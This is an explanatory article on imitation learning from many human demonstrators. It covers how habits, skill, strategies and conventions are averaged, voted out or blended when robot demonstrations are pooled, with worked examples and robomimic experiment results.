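# Separating personal style from shared task intent in demonstrations by many people

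## What differs between people who demonstrate the same task

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a robot or software agent learns a task from recordings of others performing it, called demonstrations. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than programming it or defining a numerical score for performance. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour serves as training data. Robotics researchers usually call a demonstrator who controls the robot remotely an operator.

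Large datasets need many demonstrators, who share a task intent, meaning what they are trying to achieve, but pursue it in different ways. Their recordings therefore contain a great deal that is unrelated to that intent, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats deciding what to imitate as a central difficulty of the field. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) attributes the variation to differences in skill, habits and preferred strategies. Even professionals with exact instructions can vary widely. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier finding that airline pilots flew a prescribed flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one recording and ignore the rest. Using everyone's recordings requires separating the task intent from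 style, which is any stable way in which one demonstrator's behaviour differs from another's on the same task.

### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A demonstration is usually a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A state describes the situation at one instant, such as the positions of a robot's joints and nearby objects. An action is what the demonstrator does next. Some recordings, such as ordinary videos, contain states without actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, with higher numbers for better ones, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers.

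The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes methods that learn how an expert acts from methods that learn why. Its definition allows "the expert" to be any number of people but assigns them a single policy for the learner to approximate, so it does not separately represent differences between them.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1988. It needs no trial runs, but small errors can carry the robot into states that nobody recorded, where it makes larger ones. Its only measure of success is agreement with the recordings, so it also copies motions that the task doesn't need. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer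 Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) measured this copying by training a robot policy on 100 demonstrations of moving a block, then repeating the training with up to 80 of them replaced by recordings that contained pauses and detours. With 80 replaced, the average wrist path in the demonstrations was 0.215 metres longer than in the clean set, and the trained robot's own path grew by 0.194 metres, about 90% as much.

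Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, and then derives a policy from it. The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. One that is zero everywhere makes every trajectory equally good, including the recorded ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this ambiguity through a rule about probabilities. Where actions have predictable results, a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) has the probability

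P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Learning consists of finding the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The "maximum entropy" of the name means that the resulting distribution matches the demonstrators' average behaviour on a chosen list of features, and expresses no preference beyond that. Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with features such as road type and the number of left turns. They fitted one reward function to all 25 and called it a "collective utility function".

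Adversarial imitation trains a policy without a separate step to recover a reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method, modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrators' state-action pairs from the policy's. The policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrators'. At the optimum, the policy reaches the same states and takes the same actions there as the demonstrators, in the same proportions. Training requires a robot or a simulator in which the policy can practise. Li and colleagues object that the method assumes a single expert, so nothing in the training encourages the policy to keep different people's behaviour separate.

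### Ten people and a cup

Suppose ten people each put a cup on a shelf twenty times, with an obstacle between the cup and the shelf. Sensors record the positions of the cup, the obstacle and both hands, along with how the hands move next. Six people pass the obstacle on the left and four on the right. Seven tap the cup with a finger before they lift it. All ten use the right hand, although the left would also work. Their speeds vary, and a few need two or three attempts to grip the cup.

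A habit is a recurring action that the task does not require. When all or nearly all demonstrators in the data share it, it is a convention. A strategy is one of several distinct ways of completing the task. With random error and skill, that makes five sources of variation, and they leave different traces in the recordings:

| Source | In the cup example | Between one person's attempts | Between people |
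|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The hand drifts a centimetre off its path | Changes every time | No stable difference |
| Skill | Fumbled grips, hesitation | Improves with practice | Differs by degree |
| Personal habit | The tap | Nearly constant | Present in some, absent in others |
| Strategy | Left or right of the obstacle | Constant, or switches | A few distinct versions |
| Convention | The right hand | Constant | The same |

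Comparing the ten demonstrators with one another cannot reveal a convention they all share, because it differs only between them and people outside the dataset, such as left-handers.

Pace has no row in the table because it can come from skill or from habit, and the two are hard to separate in real data. Robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations for simulated robot tasks, labels two of its six operators Better, two Okay and two Worse. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, compared the top and bottom pairs on a task in which the robot puts a square nut on a rod. The Worse operators' demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average. Failed grasps do not account for the whole difference, because the Worse operators still took 1.74 times as long from grasp to success in demonstrations that needed only one grasp. A learner that separates these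 operators by speed will therefore largely separate them by skill too.

Skill also changes while a dataset is being built. The Maniformer team followed six operators for five to seven weeks, and their rates rose from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. One operator's demonstrations may therefore differ more between the first and last weeks than two operators' demonstrations do on the same day, and a learner given only the operator's name will fit a single style to both weeks.

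Even beginners show personal differences that have little to do with skill. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which presents a portable system for controlling robot arms remotely, describes ten newcomers who used two arms to split a toy egg. All of them worked in the same room, but each brought the arms together in a distinct region of the workspace. When one user repeated the task in several places, that user's region also moved, largely because the height and placement of the equipment altered the user's posture. What looks like personal style is therefore partly an effect of the room, and no analysis of the recordings can separate the two if each demonstrator records in only one place.

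Strategy is separate from skill, since two people can take different routes and be equally good. In *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, Chen (2020) distinguishes heterogeneous strategy from heterogeneous performance and develops different algorithms for each. Li and colleagues also note that the same person may decide differently in the same situation.

The hardest judgement is often whether an action is a habit or part of the task. The seven people may tap the cup to find out whether it is full, which would make the tap part of the task. In a Maniformer experiment, a robot had to pick up a block with the nearer arm, but the block lay outside its cameras' view. Policies learned from operators who already knew where the block was and reached straight for it chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than chance. When the operators first made the robot lean over and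 look, the trained policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. The lean makes the path longer, just as a detour does, so a filter that kept only the shortest demonstrations would have removed it.

### Writing the action as a sum

A simple model puts most of these sources into one line. For demonstrator i in state s,

aᵢ(s) = g(s) + c(s) + pᵢ(s) + ε,

where g is the task part, c the convention, pᵢ the personal part and ε the noise, which averages out to zero over many attempts. Say that near the shelf the task calls for an upward speed of 20 centimetres per second. All ten people lift 3 faster than they need to, one of them adds another 2, and on one attempt an error takes off 1. The recording contains the number 24 and no trace of how it came about. Averaging over attempts and people can shrink the last two terms, provided that the personal parts cancel. It does nothing to separate g from c,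 which always arrive together.

The model fails at the obstacle. Suppose the hand must swerve at 10 centimetres per second to get past, and count left as −10 and right as +10. If g is the average of the ten people, it is −2, which sends the hand almost straight into the obstacle, and people get past it only because of their personal parts. If g is instead −10, the four people who pass on the right have personal parts of +20, which reverse the task part. Neither value describes the task, because the task allows two groups of actions and rules out those between them. A person who alternates between the sides also has no stable personal part.

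Treating each demonstration as the sum of a task part and a personal part still works among people who follow the same strategy, so one fix is to give each strategy its own task part. A person or an algorithm then has to determine which strategy each recording follows. Pace needs a different fix because working at half speed multiplies the velocity of the whole movement by one half, rather than adding a personal part to it.

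Inferring rewards handles the obstacle better than copying actions does, because two different routes can earn the same reward. Under the maximum-entropy rule, if six people in ten go left and the routes are otherwise equal, the left route's reward is higher by ln(6/4), or about 0.4, and both routes remain likely. Chen and colleagues build on this by adding a strategy reward to a task reward. In their example, every tennis player wants to win, but some rush the net and others wait for a chance to counter. Under the same rule, however, a learner can still record a habit as something people value. Seven people in ten tap the cup, so if tapping is among the features, and trajectories with and without the tap are otherwise alike, the fitted reward for a tap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

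### Labels and aims

How much of this a learner can separate depends on the labels that come with the recordings. Some datasets mark which person made each recording. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 134,806 recordings of a remotely controlled two-armed robot, with an anonymous operator number and a time of collection, so users can also tell early work from late. Chen and colleagues' method needs strategy labels, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a different strategy. Quality labels may apply to people, as in robomimic, or to single demonstrations, as in the ranked datasets that the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes. Many datasets have no labels. Li and colleagues designed their method for that case, but the groups it finds need not correspond to people.

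Demonstrators' identities can sometimes substitute for quality labels. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a share αᵢ of demonstrator i's state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from a suboptimal one. These two policies are the same for everybody. Since the shares differ, guessing who produced a given pair also gives evidence about whether the pair is good. The method still needs a few answers from an expert to determine which of the two groups of pairs is the good one. The model's simplicity also limits it, because two fully skilled people must behave identically. If one always passes the obstacle on the left and the other always on the right, the model has to treat this as a difference in skill.

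Pan and colleagues aim to remove style so that a policy performs the task well whoever demonstrated it. The other aim is to reproduce a chosen style. In the dataset of Allshire and colleagues, two operators took 59 and 205 seconds on average to fold a T-shirt. A single policy trained on everyone's recordings, with the operator's number in its instructions, folded more slowly and less neatly when given the slower operator's number.

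The two aims call for different treatment of the same recordings, although the robot will use its right hand in either case. Someone who only wants the cup on the shelf can discard the tap and the fumbling but must keep one of the two routes whole. Someone who wants a robot that moves like a particular person must keep the tap and the route, and discard only the random error.

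## What pooling does to a learned policy

The simplest way to use demonstrations from many people is pooling, which means training one policy on all of them without identifying who produced each one. The pooled demonstrations then contain several actions for nearly the same state. The effect on each person's style depends on how the policy turns those actions into one.

### Squared error and the average action

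For continuous actions such as speeds and angles, behaviour cloning often measures disagreement with the recordings by squared error. Suppose the recordings contain n actions a₁, …, aₙ for one state, and the policy outputs x there. The training penalty is

L(x) = (a₁ − x)² + … + (aₙ − x)².

The penalty's slope with respect to x is −2[(a₁ − x) + … + (aₙ − x)], which is zero only at the minimum, x = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n. A network flexible enough to treat each state separately therefore outputs the average of the actions recorded in that state. A larger network or longer training only brings its output closer to that average.

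Each recorded moment counts once in this sum, so people who supply more data in a state have more weight. Recording equipment usually samples at a fixed rate, which gives slower people more weight. If the two people folding T-shirts in Allshire and colleagues' dataset folded the same number of shirts, the slower one would supply about 3.5 times as much data.

Averaging works well when people scatter around one good action. Suppose 16 people try to put a cup on a marked spot, and each has a stable offset to the left or right. The offsets are independent and centred on the spot, with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, so the standard deviation of their average is 4/√16, or 1 millimetre. If the lighting also makes all 16 place the cup 3 millimetres too far to the right, averaging does not reduce this shared error. The root-mean-square error falls from √(3² + 4²) = 5 millimetres for one person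 to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, for the pooled policy. Adding more people can bring it closer to 3, but not below. Adding recordings from the same 16 people does not lower it, because their offsets are stable.

Many habits are partly shared. If any two people's offsets have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because many of them had the same instructor, the standard deviation of the average over 16 people is 4√(0.25 + 0.75/16), or about 2.2 millimetres. It stays above 2 millimetres no matter how many people are added.

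Averaging fails when people choose between distinct strategies, as in the cup example, yet training with squared error favors it. Suppose half the people steer 30 degrees to the left of an obstacle (−30) and half steer 30 degrees to the right (+30). The average, 0, leads straight into the obstacle and has a squared error of 30² = 900 on every example. An output of −30 has no error on half the examples and a squared error of 60² = 3,600 on the others, which averages 1,800. The collision therefore has half the average squared error of either safe route.

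The peaks at −30 and +30 are modes, meaning separate peaks in the distribution of actions that people take in the same situation. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, recorded demonstrations in which a surgical robot grasped tissue in either of two ways. A policy with a single output averaged the two and never succeeded. Another policy lost one of the two ways during training but still succeeded in 85% of attempts, so on this task losing one way did far less damage than averaging both. Datres and colleagues add that a policy that averages can also succeed by luck, when the action between two modes happens to work.

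In each state, the policy averages over only the people who reached that state. Once the hand is well to the left of the obstacle, all the nearby recordings come from people who went left, and they agree. The recordings conflict only at the fork, where a small error may be enough to tip the policy onto one side. This would explain a result from Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), who recorded 96 demonstrations of a simulated arm passing six obstacles, with four demonstrations for each of 24 routes, in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*. Two policies with a single output reached the finish in 67% and 83% of attempts, averaged over six training runs. For the 83% policy, the spread across runs matches what five runs that always succeed and one that always fails would produce, which is plausible because the arm always starts in the same place and a single-output policy repeats one path.

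### Outputs that keep several modes

A mixture-density head is an output layer that produces several bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a weight. In the steering example, it can place one curve at −30 and another at +30 with equal weights, and the robot then draws an action from one of them. An engineer has to choose the number of curves in advance. If there are too few, one curve has to cover two routes, and its best-fitting centre is again their average.

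*Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to propose several action sequences at once. Each training example changes only the proposal closest to the recorded sequence, so each proposal moves towards the average of the examples it already fits best. Two proposals can settle at −30 and +30. A separate part of the network learns to score each proposal by predicting how close it will be to the recording, and the robot carries out the one with the best score. This method did better than a diffusion policy and ordinary behaviour cloning on a real humanoid robot that loaded a dishwasher and wiped a whiteboard.

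Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action in several small steps. Training a flow policy mixes random noise z with a recorded action a to get an intermediate point (1 − t)z + ta, with t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction a − z from that point. In use, the policy starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions. Training still uses squared error, so the network learns an average, but only over the recorded actions that could have produced that intermediate point. Near t = 0, those actions include both routes. As t grows, the point lies clearly on one side, and the average covers only one route.

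Such policies can still produce actions between the modes. Similar noise values lead to similar actions, so some values between those that send the policy left and those that send it right must lead into the obstacle. The network can narrow that range only by changing its output very sharply. Datres and colleagues measured this on four simulated navigation tasks. On two of them, the outputs changed sharply between routes, almost no noise values led to invalid paths, and the policies succeeded 100% and 99% of the time. On the other two, which had 16 routes each, the outputs changed more gradually. About half of the noise values tested between routes led to invalid paths, and success fell to 47% and 41%, although the policies covered all or nearly all of the routes.

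A diffusion policy can also lose modes. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports tasks on which an ordinary diffusion policy dropped some of the demonstrated strategies, and introduces a training method that restores them. With this method, the success rate stayed about the same on simulated tasks with two strategies, but fell on two real tasks, from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%. Someone who only wants the task done may therefore prefer the policy that has lost a strategy.

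Many popular test datasets contain little conflict for a policy to preserve. Datres and colleagues grouped similar states, counted the distinct continuations, and found an average of 1.0 to 1.2 modes per state in five simulated benchmarks. The tissue-grasping data had an average of 2.3 when they looked 30 actions ahead. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with single-output policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks and found large differences only on a few tasks that demand precision. They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples came from different modes. Success at pushing a T-shaped block fell only from 97% to 95%. Their explanation is that observations have so many dimensions that two recordings rarely show conflicting actions in nearly the same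 state. In an illustration where the recordings did conflict, the single-output policy produced an action between the conflicting ones. *MARS Policy* (2026) builds on the same pattern by keeping several modes at ambiguous decision points and predicting a single action elsewhere.

### Switching between people midway

A policy that represents every mode correctly can still blend people over time. Write πᵢ(a | s) for the probability that demonstrator i takes action a in state s, and wᵢ(s) for that person's share of the recordings there. A pooled policy that fits the data perfectly is

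π(a | s) = w₁(s) π₁(a | s) + … + wₙ(s) πₙ(a | s).

Sampling an action from this policy is equivalent to picking a person at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and then acting as that person would. The policy samples again at each step, so it may switch to someone else. This does little harm where the state shows what has happened so far. For example, once the hand is to the left of the obstacle, people who went right have a share of zero, so the policy cannot switch to them. Where the state does not show earlier choices, the policy can keep switching between people.

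*WarmPrior* (2026) illustrates the problem using an agent that can pass above or below obstacles. The policy receives only the agent's horizontal position and outputs its height, so it can switch sides at any step, and the path oscillates between the two. If both sides are equally likely at each step, the chance of staying on one side for ten steps is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

Real robots encounter this when a camera image leaves something out. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) gives handedness and subgoals as examples of hidden causes that persist through a demonstration but differ between demonstrations. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot holding a piece of bread that it may be about to put in a pan or return to a plate, where the images for the two cases are nearly identical. Lian, Yu and colleagues note that human demonstrators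 vary from one recording to another but keep to their choice within each.

Always taking the most common action does not solve this. Suppose a task has three steps, each with an optional extra motion, recorded as 1 if made and 0 if skipped. Three people perform the plans 110, 101 and 011. At each step, two of the three people make the motion, so a policy that takes the majority action based only on the step number performs 111. It makes all three extra motions, although each person made only two. If the motions are button presses and pressing all three buttons jams the machine, the policy always fails even though every demonstration succeeded.

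A policy that samples instead makes each motion with probability 2/3. It performs one of the three recorded plans with probability 12/27, or 44%. Yet at every step it makes the motion exactly as often as the demonstrators do. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that, in a fully observed task, a policy without memory can reproduce how often demonstrators with memory visit each state. Adversarial imitation, as Ho and Ermon defined it, compares single state-action pairs, so its discriminator could not distinguish this policy from the three people.

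### Blocks of actions and memory

One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a block of several actions from one observation and carries out all or part of it before predicting again. If the block covers all three steps, the policy chooses among the complete plans 110, 101 and 011, and 111 has probability zero. Blocks that cover only part of the task still leave fewer chances to switch. In the ten-step example, blocks of five reduce the number of draws from ten to two, and the chance of staying on one side rises from 1 in 512 to 1 in 2.

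Chunking helps only if the output can represent several modes. Under squared error, the best block for the three plans is still their average, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats coordination over time and representing several strategies as separate problems: chunking improves coordination without preventing averaging, and representing several strategies does not prevent switching between them midway.

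A policy can still switch strategies between blocks. *SEAM* (2026) attributes this to generating each new block from independent noise, since two noise values can lead to incompatible strategies even when the observation has hardly changed. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) measured this switching on the 24-route task of Jia and colleagues. With independent noise, 3.97% of successive predictions changed route while passing the same obstacles, and the robot succeeded in 73.1% of attempts. Aligning the noise with the movement already under way lowered the switching rate to 3.17% and raised success to 79.0%.

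Long blocks of actions make a robot slow to react, because it does not use new observations until a block ends. Liu and colleagues tested both effects on the task with the T-shaped block. Without disturbances, executing whole action blocks succeeded in 64.0% of attempts and predicting afresh at every step in 48.9%. Under strong random disturbances, whole action blocks succeeded in 13.0% and fresh predictions in 29.5%. Their own method also predicts at every step, but it draws several candidate plans and favours those closest to the previous plan and to the output of a well-trained policy. It succeeded in 54.4% of attempts without disturbances and 31.7% with them. An older technique averages each new action block with the previous one, which can bring back the original problem if the two follow different strategies.

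However, consistency is probably not the main reason chunking is popular. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that chose one action at a time, from an observation several steps old, did as well as policies that carried out blocks of actions. The trained policies showed little sign of multiple modes, so the experiment provides little evidence about data in which demonstrators really conflict.

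Memory of earlier observations addresses the cause directly. In the three-step example, a policy that remembers making the first two motions can only be following the plan 110, so it leaves out the third. Lian and colleagues built 12 simulated tasks in which the current image is ambiguous. A policy that saw only that image succeeded in 9.0% of attempts. Adding the last four images raised success to 10.4%, while adding four images spread over the last sixteen raised it to 28.1%, which suggests that the memory has to reach back to a moment when the choice was visible. Their method, which condenses recent images into a compact summary, reached 45.8%. But Liu and colleagues note that longer memory can make policies worse when demonstrations are few.

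### Low temperature as a vote

When a policy chooses among separate options, such as moves in a game, engineers often adjust its probabilities with a setting called temperature, written τ. In the usual form, the adjusted probability of option y is

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all options. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the most probable option takes all the probability.

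Lowering the sampling temperature τ makes a pooled policy act like a majority vote, except that the winning move needs only more support than any other single move. Suppose 40% of players choose the right move in some position and the other 60% divide evenly among three wrong ones, at 20% each. The policy is right 40% of the time at τ = 1, 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04) or 57% of the time at τ = 0.5, and 99.7% of the time at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, it always chooses the right move, although most players got it wrong. If the 60% had all made the same mistake, the policy would always make that mistake in this limit.

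Voting affects habits in the same way. A policy at very low temperature always taps the cup if seven people in ten do, and never taps it if only three in ten do.

### Surpassing every demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model trained only to imitate a group can do better than its best member. Their theorems rest on these assumptions:

- All experts answer the same range of inputs, and every possible input can occur in training.
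- For each training input, every expert is equally likely to supply the answer.
- The learner has unlimited data and can represent any function.
- The score of an answer depends only on the input and that answer.

Under these conditions the learner reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. Without a change of temperature, its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

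Lowering the temperature can make the model outperform the best expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the model's most probable answer would beat that expert. They give two cases in which it does. In one, a single expert is usually right and otherwise answers at random. In the other, each expert is perfect on a separate part of the inputs and guesses elsewhere, and the test includes at least two of those parts. The split of 40, 20, 20 and 20 arises in the second case if one of five experts knows the answer and the other four guess among four options, since the right answer gets 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 40%.

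To test the idea, they trained 50-million-parameter models on chess games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

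At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. For the model capped at 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

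Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. To support this, they found that players' moves in the same position varied less in the datasets with higher caps. The evidence is thin because it covers only three datasets and only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Hardly any position occurs twice beyond about move 15, so the "vote" there depends on the network treating similar positions alike.

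Chess also avoids the problem of the plan 111. The model's input includes every move played so far, so no earlier choice is hidden, and a move is equally strong whoever played the previous ones. A robot whose only input is the current camera image has neither advantage. The theorems do not cover tasks in which the value of one action depends on a hidden earlier one.

Later work relaxed the assumption that all experts contribute equally. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained language models on statements about fictional people and places from simulated experts. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model at low temperature answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. A model can still surpass every expert if people speak more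 often about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's score on an input, g is that expert's share of the training data for it, and E is the average over test inputs. In robot data, this would mean that the operator who is better at grasping also supplies more of the grasping recordings. It gives no help with a convention, because nobody in the data does otherwise.

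### When pooling erases, keeps or blends a habit

The outcome depends on how people's actions are distributed in a state and on how the policy chooses among them:

| What people do | Average action | New sample at each step | Most common action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small independent offsets around one good action | Nearly cancel | Become jitter | Nearly cancel |
| Three in ten tap the cup | A faint movement towards a tap | A tap in about 30% of attempts | No tap |
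| Seven in ten tap the cup | A larger movement that may still miss the cup | A tap in about 70% of attempts | A tap every time |
| Everyone uses the right hand | Right hand | Right hand | Right hand |
| Some go left and some right | A path between the routes | Either route, with switching if the state hides the choice | The more common route |
| Linked choices that the state hides | A mixture of the plans | Often a plan that nobody performed | Possibly such a plan every time |

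With an averaging policy, pooling erases a habit if people's deviations are independent and centred on what the task requires, and if actions between the demonstrated ones also work. With a voting policy, pooling erases a habit if some alternative is more common wherever the habit could begin. A convention survives under every method. Voting also preserves the most common habit and makes the robot follow it every time. A policy that samples can preserve a rarer habit. Once the robot has visibly begun that habit, the policy will tend to finish it, because most recordings of that state come from people who finished it.

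A policy trained on pooled demonstrations blends people's behavior incoherently if their actions conflict in the same state and it averages them. It also does so if later actions must fit earlier ones, but the policy cannot tell what the earlier ones were and decides each step separately. More data of the same kind does not prevent either problem. How common a behavior is in the pooled data depends on the number of recordings rather than the number of people, so one operator who records many demonstrations can outweigh all the others.

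## What happens when robot operators' demonstrations are pooled

Demonstrations from more operators cover more of the situations a robot may meet, but they also contain more conflicting actions for the same situation. Finding out which effect is larger takes experiments on recordings labeled by operator.

### Six operators, 50 demonstrations each

Most of these experiments use robomimic, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Two were experienced (Better), two adequate (Okay) and two inexperienced (Worse). In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can from a large bin to a small one. Square, the task with the nut and rod, takes more precision. One experienced operator also recorded 200 demonstrations of each task for comparison.

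The single operator's 200 demonstrations produced better policies than the 300 from six people. On Square, a policy without memory succeeded in 78.7% of attempts when trained on the single operator's data and 52.7% when trained on the six operators' data. The drop was smaller for a recurrent policy, which carries information forward from earlier observations: from 84.0% to 78.0%. The single operator was also more skilled than most of the six, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pooling.

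Mandlekar and colleagues also trained policies on single groups and on pairs of groups, with these success rates on Square:

| Training data | Policy without memory | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Worse | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 Okay | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 Better | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 Better and 100 Okay | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| 100 Better and 100 Worse | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the Worse operators' demonstrations to the Better operators' lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points for the policy without memory but raised it by about 7 points for the recurrent policy. The recurrent policy also had a mixture-density head. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single action, the success rate on the six-operator data fell, including a relative drop of 58% on a two-arm task.

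The combined sets are twice as large as the single-group sets, so the table does not show how many Better demonstrations would have had the same effect as the 100 Worse ones.

### One group's demonstrations in units of another's

Guo and colleagues compared kinds of demonstrations using what they call the data multiple, which is the number of demonstrations of one kind that a policy needs to reach a given success rate, divided by the number of Better demonstrations it needs to reach the same rate. On the Square task, they trained 768 recurrent policies with mixture outputs on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations. The Worse operators supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each set.

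If a policy succeeds with probability q, its log-odds of success are ln(q/(1 − q)). For each mix of operators, the log-odds rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Guo and colleagues fitted parallel lines, so the horizontal gap between two lines is the logarithm of the data multiple, which is how many times as many demonstrations one mix needs to match the other's success rate. In one training run, the all-Worse line lay 0.73 to the right of the all-Better line, a multiple of e^0.73, or about 2.1. The multiple averaged 1.55 over 24 runs, with a 95% interval from 1.39 to 1.73, so it took about 62 Worse demonstrations to match the success rate from 40 Better ones.

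That figure depends on robomimic's rule that an attempt must succeed within 25 seconds. Guo and colleagues let each attempt run for up to 200 seconds and noted when it first succeeded, so they could score the same policies under several limits. At 100 seconds, the multiple fell to 1.11. Policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while those trained on 100 Better demonstrations succeeded in 55% and 57%. Most of the gap on Square therefore came from differences in pace, which the policies had copied from their operators. Pace still matters to anyone who pays for a robot's time, because even with the longer limit the Worse-trained policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

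On Can, the multiple fell only from 1.88 at 25 seconds to 1.61 at 100 seconds. On a log scale, the longer limit removed 24% of the gap on Can, compared with 75% on Square. Policies trained on the Worse operators' Can demonstrations fail more often even with plenty of time, and the experiment does not show why.

### The extra cost of mixing people

Suppose that each demonstration in a mixed set keeps the value it has in a set from its own group. A set with a share p of Worse demonstrations should then need k_add(p) times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set, where

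1/k_add(p) = (1 − p) + p/k

and k is the all-Worse multiple. Guo and colleagues call this the additive prediction. For a half-and-half set on Square at 25 seconds, 1/k_add is 0.5 + 0.5/1.55, or 0.82, so k_add is 1.22. Where 100 Better demonstrations are enough, a half-and-half set should need 122. It actually needed about 137, or 13% more than predicted, with an interval from 6% to 21%.

This excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so late finishes do not explain it. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on half Better and half Worse demonstrations succeeded in 47% of attempts, against 52% for policies trained only on Worse ones. With 24 demonstrations, the two kinds of set did equally well. On Can, the excess was 9%, with an interval from 1% to 17%.

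One possible cause is that slower operators get extra weight in training, since Worse demonstrations supplied 66% of the training examples in a half-and-half set. Guo and colleagues trained another 576 policies, half of them with a procedure that samples every demonstration equally often. The excess was 14% with this procedure and 15% without it.

Pooling lowered success even when both operators were skilled. With 40 demonstrations in total, policies trained on one Better operator's demonstrations had log-odds of success 0.60 higher on average than policies trained on 20 from each of the two Better operators (interval 0.20 to 0.99). If a pooled policy succeeded in 20% of attempts, this difference would put the single-operator policy at about 31%. Guo and colleagues also valued each operator's demonstrations separately and used those values to predict how many demonstrations mixed sets would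 need. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the results show that sets from the two Better operators needed about 40% more demonstrations than predicted, sets from the two Worse operators 21% more, and sets with equal shares from all four 51% more. The intervals are wide, but much of the increase seems to come from adding a second person.

Worse recordings are still worth using if a team already has them. Guo and colleagues added an equal number of Worse demonstrations to sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 Better ones, and success rose in all four cases. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped as much as adding 18.4 Better ones would have, compared with about 26 under the additive prediction. Recording new Worse demonstrations is harder to justify because they also take nearly twice as long as Better ones. At the 25-second limit, replacing Better operators with Worse ones saves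 money only if the Worse operators earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay.

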